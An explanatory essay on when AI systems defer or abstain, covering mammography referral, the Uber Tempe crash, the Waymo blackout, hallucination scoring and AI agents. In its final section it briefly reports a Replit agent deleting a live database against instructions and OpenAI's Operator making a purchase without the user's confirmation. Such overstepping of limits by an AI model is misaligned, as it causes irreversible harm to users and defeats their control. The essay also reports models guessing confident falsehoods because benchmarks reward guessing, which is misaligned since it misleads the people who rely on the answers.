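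The Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI used AI to identify women who might need further screening after a normal mammogram. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) finds more tumours than mammography but takes too many resources to offer to everyone, so researchers at the Karolinska Institute used an AI risk score to pick out a small group whose mammograms might have missed a cancer (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). Within this group, the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among women who had an MRI scan (Hall, 2026, *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*). The AI's warning would have been of little use without an effective second test.

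### Whether the gains survive real use

Decision referral and CoDoC performed well on old images, but there are good reasons to expect worse results in a clinic. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to a stricter reference standard, less experienced photographers and a less selective group of patients. In breast imaging, the European Society of Breast Imaging's *ESR Essentials* cites a review in which AI clearly outperformed radiologists who were reading images for research, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.81. AI only about equalled radiologists when it was compared with their original decisions in consecutive screening patients.

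Decision referral has had a large test in practice. The PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed the use of Vara's software, which classifies some images as normal and has a safety net, in the German screening programme. The cancer detection rate was 18% higher with AI, and the share of recalled women who had cancer was 20% higher. The main benefit in the simulation, detecting more cancers without more false alarms, therefore seems to have carried over to real use.

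Radiologists chose when to use the software, which weakens this evidence. Researchers can adjust for differences between examinations read with and without AI, but they cannot be sure they have found them all. Another study without randomisation, also cited in the European Cancer Prevention Organization's paper, found 17% more cancers, 32% fewer false positives and 34% less reading work with AI.

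MASAI does not have this weakness, but it tested a different arrangement. A low score in Sweden meant one reader instead of two. With fully automatic decision referral, the same score would mean that the software made the decision in place of a reader, and if both readers used it, nobody might look at the images. Leibig and colleagues suggest that using it for both readers would save even more work, but that researchers would first have to study the effects, including on interval cancers. The direct test would be a randomised trial in which no radiologist reads the examinations that the software confidently classifies as normal, with follow-up until the next screening round to count missed cancers.

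## Driverless cars: a fatal crash in 2018 and a blackout in 2025

A second reader can take a few days to check a mammogram, but a car travelling at 45 mph covers 20 metres every second. A driverless car that meets something it cannot interpret can slow down, stop or request help from a person, but its response has to work within the time and road space left. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test car did none of these until it was too late. In San Francisco in 2025, many cars requested help at about the same time, and some blocked junctions while waiting for a reply.

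### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car was heading north through Tempe. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place with no crossing. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph and killed her.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

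| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | System's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
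| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing the road away from a marked crossing, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and their operators told investigators that they routinely saw people do this.

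To predict where an object would go, the software combined the object's earlier positions with a typical goal for that kind of object. It normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow the lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions. The woman's positions over several seconds showed her crossing the road, but the software kept discarding them. It predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane, neither of which would put her in the car's path.

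### Uncertainty that the system did not act on

Although each label looked definite, the changes between them were a warning that the classification was unreliable, much as disagreement within an ensemble is a warning about a job applicant's score. For more than a second the software switched between classifying the object ahead as a vehicle and as something else, but no part of the system slowed the car in response. The small drop in speed near the end was for a planned right turn.

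The car could have stopped before hitting her if it had started braking when the label changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact. It was then about 50 metres from the point where it hit her. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could build up to that at 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop.

A rule that braked hard whenever an object's label changed would itself cause accidents. Other drivers had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the crash. But slowing gently while the label is unstable has very little downside, and it leaves more time for the next measurement.

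The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The system did not alert the operator when the delay started. The car covered about 19 of its remaining 22 metres during that second.

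When the one-second delay ended, the software still could not avoid the crash within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. Tempe police found that the car could brake much harder than the software allowed. Braking that hard, the car needed about 21 metres to stop, so full braking at the start of the delay might just have prevented the crash and would at least have made the impact much slower.

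### The operator and the company

The design depended on the operator behind the wheel. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before it, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

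The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and too little protection against automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. It also listed as contributing factors the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly affected by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

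The details behind the findings on Uber are damning:

- The self-driving division had no safety department and no manager whose only job was safety.
- Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one in autumn 2017, which let it run more cars.
- Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos.
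- The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. (The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.)

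Uber removed the one-second delay, put a second person back in the car and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber reported no rise in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

### How Waymo's cars ask for help

Waymo runs the robotaxis in San Francisco with no one behind the wheel, but the cars can send questions to remote staff. The company described this arrangement in a February 2026 letter to US senator Edward Markey, who had questioned several driverless car companies. Senator Markey's office (2026) published the replies.

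The car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could proceed on its own. An available agent certified for that kind of request replies. Questions range from whether the car is clean to what path it could take around an obstacle. The agent gives advice but does not drive, and the car can reject the advice, for example if a cyclist is about to enter the suggested path. According to Waymo, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car resolves most of its questions before the answer arrives.

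This design is better than Uber's in one important respect, because the agent gets a specific question instead of having to watch an uneventful road for hours. It also needs far fewer people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio works only if few cars need help at the same time. Waymo declined to tell the senator how often its cars request help, calling the figure a trade secret.

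### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

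The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, asked Waymo for more detail after reports of cars stopping in traffic lanes and in the middle of junctions. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that, at a hearing on 9 January, the company would not give its numbers of stalled cars in public. It disclosed them three weeks later in a filing to the commission.

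According to Waymo's filing (2026), 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the cars' requests rose well above the usual level, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

The commission counts a stoppage when a car stands still for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the area. In more than 96% of them the car drove on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency crews moved by hand. It points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so fewer than 1,593 involved cars waiting for advice at dark traffic lights. The filing does not break the number down, and all these figures come from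 Waymo.

Fortune (2025) spoke to a resident who saw five Waymos crowding the junction outside his apartment. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless-car safety, told the magazine that the episode was an operational management failure and that Waymo should have halted the service sooner. According to the filing, almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension, which supports his point about timing.

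### How a queue forms

Waymo has not published enough data to reconstruct the backlog, but an example with invented numbers shows how one builds up. Suppose 600 cars share 20 agents and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the agents can handle 40 requests a minute. On a normal day each car sends a request once every 30 minutes. That makes 20 requests a minute, so on average half of the agents are free.

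Then the lights go out and each moving car asks once every 10 minutes. The first minute brings 60 requests, and the agents answer 40. A waiting car sends no new requests, so if Q cars are waiting:

new requests per minute = (600 − Q) / 10

| Minutes after the lights go out | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 seconds |
| 5 | 82 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 130 | 3 minutes |
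| 20 | 176 | 4 minutes |
| Eventually | 200 | 5 minutes |

The queue levels off with 200 cars, a third of the fleet, standing still, because the other 400 then send exactly 40 requests a minute. Within about five minutes, every new request means a wait of at least 120 seconds, the commission's threshold.

Each car has good reason to request a check at a dark signal, and a single request is almost no burden. Chow's rule assumes a fixed penalty for each review, but during a blackout that penalty rises with the number of cars already in the queue. A company that tests its cars one at a time would not notice this. The number of agents it needs depends on how often requests coincide as well as on how often cars make them.

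Doubling the staff to 40 would prevent the queue, but on a normal day those agents would be busy only a quarter of the time. Having the cars request help less often would be cheaper. If each car made a request every 15 minutes instead of every 10, the original 20 agents could just keep up. Waymo's main remedy also reduces requests. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which prepares the cars for dark signals. It has also set up an alert for sudden surges.

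Another option is to take cars off the road. Zoox, a rival company, told the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and offers fewer robotaxis if necessary. This is a more general safeguard than Waymo's blackout marker, which won't help if the next surge comes from a flood or smoke.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents answer requests also matters: an agent may have to free one car before advice can help the next. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate and could make delays escalate, but presents this as speculation.

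### When no answer comes

A driverless car needs a safe state to enter when it can't continue driving, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Arizona's 2018 rules, which the NTSB quotes, define it as a low-risk mode in which the car reaches "a reasonably safe state", such as a complete stop, after its driving system fails.

Stopping on a quiet street may be reasonably safe, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction can block a fire engine, and one that stops on a fast road is a hazard. San Francisco officials had documented dozens of unexpected stops by driverless cars before Waymo's commercial approval in August 2023, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, and emergency crews warned that such stops could delay them.

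Pulling over is usually better, but the car must be able to find a free space without help. Waymo told the senator that its cars can pull over if they lose contact with the remote staff. However, the company's filing describes cars that waited at junctions during the blackout until an agent replied. A missing answer apparently did not count as a lost connection, so a car could stay in the road while it waited. A time limit would fix this by requiring the car to cross cautiously or pull over after, say, 30 seconds without an answer.

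Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition should exclude stops that are too dangerous. Under the engineering standard for grading automated driving, a car is level 4 if it can reach this condition by itself and level 3 if it may need a person to step in. In Smith's view, a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably level 3.

A larger disaster could be much worse. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes, and after an earthquake hundreds of frozen cars could obstruct emergency vehicles. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the robotics researcher Missy Cummings calls for federal rules requiring backup remote operations. Backup staff would help with a surge of requests,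 but if the networks fail, the car has to reach a safe place without remote help.

### The safety record and the freeway restrictions

Even so, Waymo calculates in its latest analysis that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the reduction is 95%, or roughly 3 instead of 58. The analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026.

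The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, examined about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, with a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. The two percentages measure different kinds of crash over different periods, so the difference doesn't show that either is wrong.

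This is strong evidence on ordinary city driving but weaker evidence on the rarest disasters. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Crash statistics also leave out obstruction, so a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes without touching anything adds only safe miles to the record.

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another appeared to try to pass a highway patrol traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them. The department called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures.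 The ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions at the Route 101 site (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company also paused freeway driving elsewhere. It had allowed it in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

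In the blackout, the cars hesitated too much at junctions they could mostly have crossed safely, but at the construction site they kept going when they should have stopped or turned away. Lowering the threshold for asking would help there only if the cars registered some doubt about the closure, because they would have no reason to ask if they took the road to be open. Waymo's crash figures are not enough to determine how dangerous this is, because the company compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, not freeways.

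## Language models that can answer or say they do not know

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can abstain without any added mechanism, because "I don't know" is one of the texts they can produce. But when they lack an answer, they often produce a plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

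A doctor or lawyer who saw only one of these three answers would have no reason to doubt it, but seeing all three would be a clear warning because they contradict each other. One of the main ways to measure a language model's confidence relies on this kind of disagreement.

### Why the probability of the words is not enough

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these figures:

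P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × … × P(last token, given all earlier ones)

The probability a language model gives an answer applies to one exact wording. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give a probability of 0.4 to "Paris" and 0.3 each to "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". No wording reaches 0.5, although all the probability is on the right city. Long answers also get low probabilities. An answer of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.12. Researchers often correct for length by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) write in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

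A language model can also give a false answer a high probability. It has learned which words tend to follow which in its training text, so a misconception that many people have written down may get a higher probability than the truth.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem because the answer is a single letter. Charts from 2023, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions after pretraining but lost much of that calibration in post-training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others.

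Pretraining uses the same logarithmic penalty that made image classifiers over-confident, but in language models it favours calibration. If a model's probabilities were too high throughout, lowering them would reduce the penalty, so training tends to correct them. The results probably differ because a language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times, too seldom to memorise nearly all of it. Reinforcement learning has a different objective and does not tend to keep the probabilities accurate.

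### Asking, token probabilities and repeated answers

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to ask the model. Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic explored this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In their P(True) method, the model first generates several answers to a question. It then receives those answers, along with one proposed answer, and labels the proposed answer "true" or "false". The probability it assigns to "true" is its confidence in that answer.

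Another method, P(IK), short for "I know", involves training the model further to predict whether it will get a question right. In experiments, large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, but P(IK) was less well calibrated on new kinds of question.

Token probabilities require almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates them. However, they combine uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing, and companies do not always release them.

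Developers can ask a model the same question several times and compare its answers. This requires only the text of the answers, but each extra answer takes more computing. They can also combine methods or have another language model judge the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) presents scoring methods for all these options.

### Semantic entropy on a small example

Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy, measures how much the sampled answers disagree in meaning:

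1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges.
3. Add up the probability P(c) of each group c, and calculate the entropy: SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c).

When token probabilities are not available, P(c) can be the share of sampled answers in group c. The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and ln 10, or 2.30, if ten answers all differ in meaning.

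Farquhar and colleagues use the second question in this table. Sotorasib is a cancer drug, and its correct target is KRAS G12C. The counts are invented.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris" (4), "It's Paris" (3), "France's capital Paris" (3) | 1.09 | 0 |
| What is the target of sotorasib? | "KRAS G12C" (6), "KRAS G12D" (4) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

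For the drug, the sum is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.67. Semantic entropy therefore correctly flags the question about the drug before the harmless one about Paris, while a system that counted wordings would flag the Paris question first.

The team tested this on five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and school mathematics, with six open models. Across the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for the entropy of the wordings. A simplified version of P(IK) also scored 0.69, and did worse when its training questions came from a different set. P(True) improved with model size, so the ranking may not hold for today's much larger models.

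For longer texts, the researchers first split 21 short biographies by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy again performed best overall, but P(True) was slightly more accurate once the system had rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims.

The method can group answers incorrectly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method counted these as different meanings, so it flagged a correct answer.

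More seriously, the method detects only arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. If a model has learned a false claim about a drug and repeats it ten times, the semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar acknowledged this in a statement from the University of Oxford (2024) and warned that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues offer a two-part explanation for why language models guess so often. In pretraining, some errors are close to unavoidable because many facts follow no pattern. Einstein's birthday appears in thousands of texts, but other people's may appear only in an obituary. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of the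 share that never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

The general result links writing to a simpler task, which is classifying statements as valid or not:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid responses, E is the number of wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. A model can do no better than chance at classifying dates for a birthday it has never seen, so its classification error rate is about 0.5. There are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. The bound is 1 − 2/364 − δ, or about 0.99 if δ is close to zero. A model can fall below this bound only by departing from its training text, for example by abstaining far more often than the writers of that text did.

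Post-training could teach a model to say it does not know, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model does not know someone's birthday, guessing still gives it a 1-in-365 chance of a point. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by these scores, so models keep guessing.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which "I don't know" may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with invented facts gets 5 or 6.

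### A penalty that makes honesty pay

Their remedy is to penalise mistakes and to tell the model the penalty in advance. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the test chooses. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model with accurate confidence therefore scores best by answering when its confidence exceeds t and abstaining otherwise.

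| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score at 0.8 confidence | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2.) This is Chow's rule in another form. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses R = 1 point and an error loses E = 1/(1 − t) points, so the threshold 1 − R/E equals t.

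Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. Stating the threshold t in each question is new, and it lets a model abstain more often when errors are more serious. An examiner can then check whether the model abstains more as t rises, without asking it for a probability.

Calibration error, which some benchmarks already report, does not measure whether a model avoids inventing answers. A model that invented a false answer to every question and gave each one a confidence of 0% would have a perfect calibration score.

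### Two OpenAI models compared

OpenAI's web page *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanies a paper, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison for a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), and also ran the models with an instruction never to abstain.

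| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini, 2025 | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, 2025 | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, 2026 | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, 2026 | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Ranking the two models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it gave about three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Its lead came from guessing and disappeared when both models had to guess.

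The last four rows also show how well GPT-5-mini chose which questions to decline. The instruction made it answer about 62 percentage points more of the test, adding 6 points of correct answers and 56 of wrong ones. Fewer than one in ten of the answers it had been withholding would have been right. But when it was free to abstain, it was wrong more often than right on the questions it answered, so its confidence threshold for answering was much too low for any serious use.

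### What happens when the penalty is stated

The *Nature* paper also tests a simple safeguard on four larger models. Each model answers every SimpleQA question twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they are inconsistent. The penalised scores are averages per question, with 1 point deducted for each error.

| Model | Accuracy, without and with safeguard | Score with unstated penalty, without and with safeguard | Score with stated penalty, without and with safeguard |
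|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when errors were penalised. Merely stating the penalty also raised all four scores, so the models could adjust to it to some extent.

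The four models did not adjust enough. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points and the model was told this, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

### Replies to the argument

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, but argues that this worsens an existing problem. In its view, fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and post-training adds more by rewarding confident answers whether or not they are correct. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is not inevitable, because a program could look up a fixed list of questions, use a calculator for sums and answer "I don't know" to everything else. This is true, but such a program would be nearly useless. The practical question is how many questions a model must decline to answer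 to reach an acceptable error rate.

The argument also does not show how much of the problem comes from scoring, because GPT-5-mini and o4-mini differ in many ways besides their tendency to abstain. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with different rewards. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) comes closer to this by training models with a reward that depends on both their stated confidence and whether they are right.

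The 2025 paper, three of whose four authors work at OpenAI, places much of the responsibility on benchmark designers. Developers decide which scores to pursue, and a company can release a model that abstains often while the old leaderboards are still in place, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini.

Kalai and colleagues concede in the *Nature* paper that tests without a stated threshold are closer to everyday use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. A hospital or law firm could put a threshold in its system's standing instructions, but would first have to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The paper's scoring also does not cover hedged answers such as "probably in autumn", which may be the most useful kind.

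### AA-Omniscience and the models of late 2026

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs the best-known test that penalises wrong answers. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields that include health and law (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces a question that asks for the year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a particular phrase. Models get no search tools, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

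With c correct answers, i wrong ones, p partly correct ones and a abstentions, the two main measures are:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + i + p + a)

hallucination rate = i / (i + p + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, not among all its answers. The net score corresponds to a penalty of 1, or a threshold of 50%.

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%.

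The best models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of the test with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This version is harder than the original because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Models do about equally well on the published and secret questions, so memorising the published answers probably doesn't explain the gains.

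The two figures for Fable 5.2 imply that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong and that its hallucination rate is still near 57%. It makes fewer mistakes than earlier models largely because it has more knowledge. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, was more likely than Fable 5 to attempt an answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it was more accurate but also gave more wrong answers, which left the net score unchanged.

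A stricter penalty changes the picture. This table applies the penalties of 3 and 9 to the published results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 43 | −1 | −133 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 43 | −4 | −147 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (new version of the test) | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |

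Even the leading model does worse than one that never answers, if judged by the standard of a user who wants at least 90% confidence. This judgment may be too harsh, because the instructions did not mention a penalty of 9 for wrong answers, and the model might have abstained more if they had.

Other developers have reduced guessing more directly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Google's Gemini 4 has the lowest rate, at 4% for two of its versions. If one of these versions answered only half the questions correctly, it would get 2% wrong and score 32 with a penalty of 9, far above Fable 5.2. Which model is best therefore depends on how much harm an error does.

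The hallucination rate can also mislead when read alone, because a model can achieve a low rate by declining almost every question. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. OpenAI points out that having very little knowledge can make it easier for a model to recognise its limits. A model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one with some knowledge has to estimate its confidence in an answer.

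Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in the company's main ranking of models. This is close to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to change the scores that developers already care about instead of adding separate tests for hallucination.

### Invented microbes and radiotherapy incidents

A model that abstains well on one kind of question may not do so on another. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models with 200 invented names of microbes. The models had to assign each microbe to a group according to how much they knew about it, and the prompt allowed "NA" for unknown species. Of 11,399 responses, 66% were correctly "NA" and 34% claimed some knowledge of a species that does not exist. The rate of false claims ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama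 model.

GPT-5 correctly answered "NA" for 97.5% of the invented names and Grok 4 for 96%, yet their hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience were 81% and 64%. The tests differ in several ways, but a likely explanation is that a made-up name matches nothing in the training text, while a difficult question about a real drug or court case matches plenty of related material that the model can use to build a wrong answer. A hospital that tested a model only with fictitious diseases could greatly overestimate its reliability.

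Clinical work also involves longer texts, where one false statement may appear among many true ones. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* tested four models on analysing the root causes of radiotherapy safety incidents, with experts assessing the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro included fabricated or inaccurate information in 11% of cases, Grok 3 in 29%, GPT-4o in 32% and o3 in 61%. All four performed satisfactorily on relevance, comprehensiveness and the quality of their justifications, so a well-argued analysis could still contain false information.

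All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Withholding the whole analysis would be a poor remedy when most of it is sound. The model would instead have to mark each doubtful statement, as Farquhar and colleagues did with the biographies. This requires generating several extra answers for every claim.

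## AI agents: measuring consistency and confidence over whole tasks

A doctor can check a chatbot's answer for false statements before treating anyone. AI agents leave less room for checking because they act as well as write. In an agent, a language model chooses an action, such as searching the web, running code or changing a booking, receives the result, and chooses again until the task ends. A useful confidence score has to cover the whole chain of actions, some of which may have taken effect before a person sees the score.

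### How errors build up over many steps

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failed step ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is then pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Real agents can do better than this because they can try again after an error message. They can also do worse if a misreading at the start makes every later step wrong.

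A low confidence score at the end of a task comes too late if the agent has already done something that can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues mention an agent from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which bought something without the user's confirmation.

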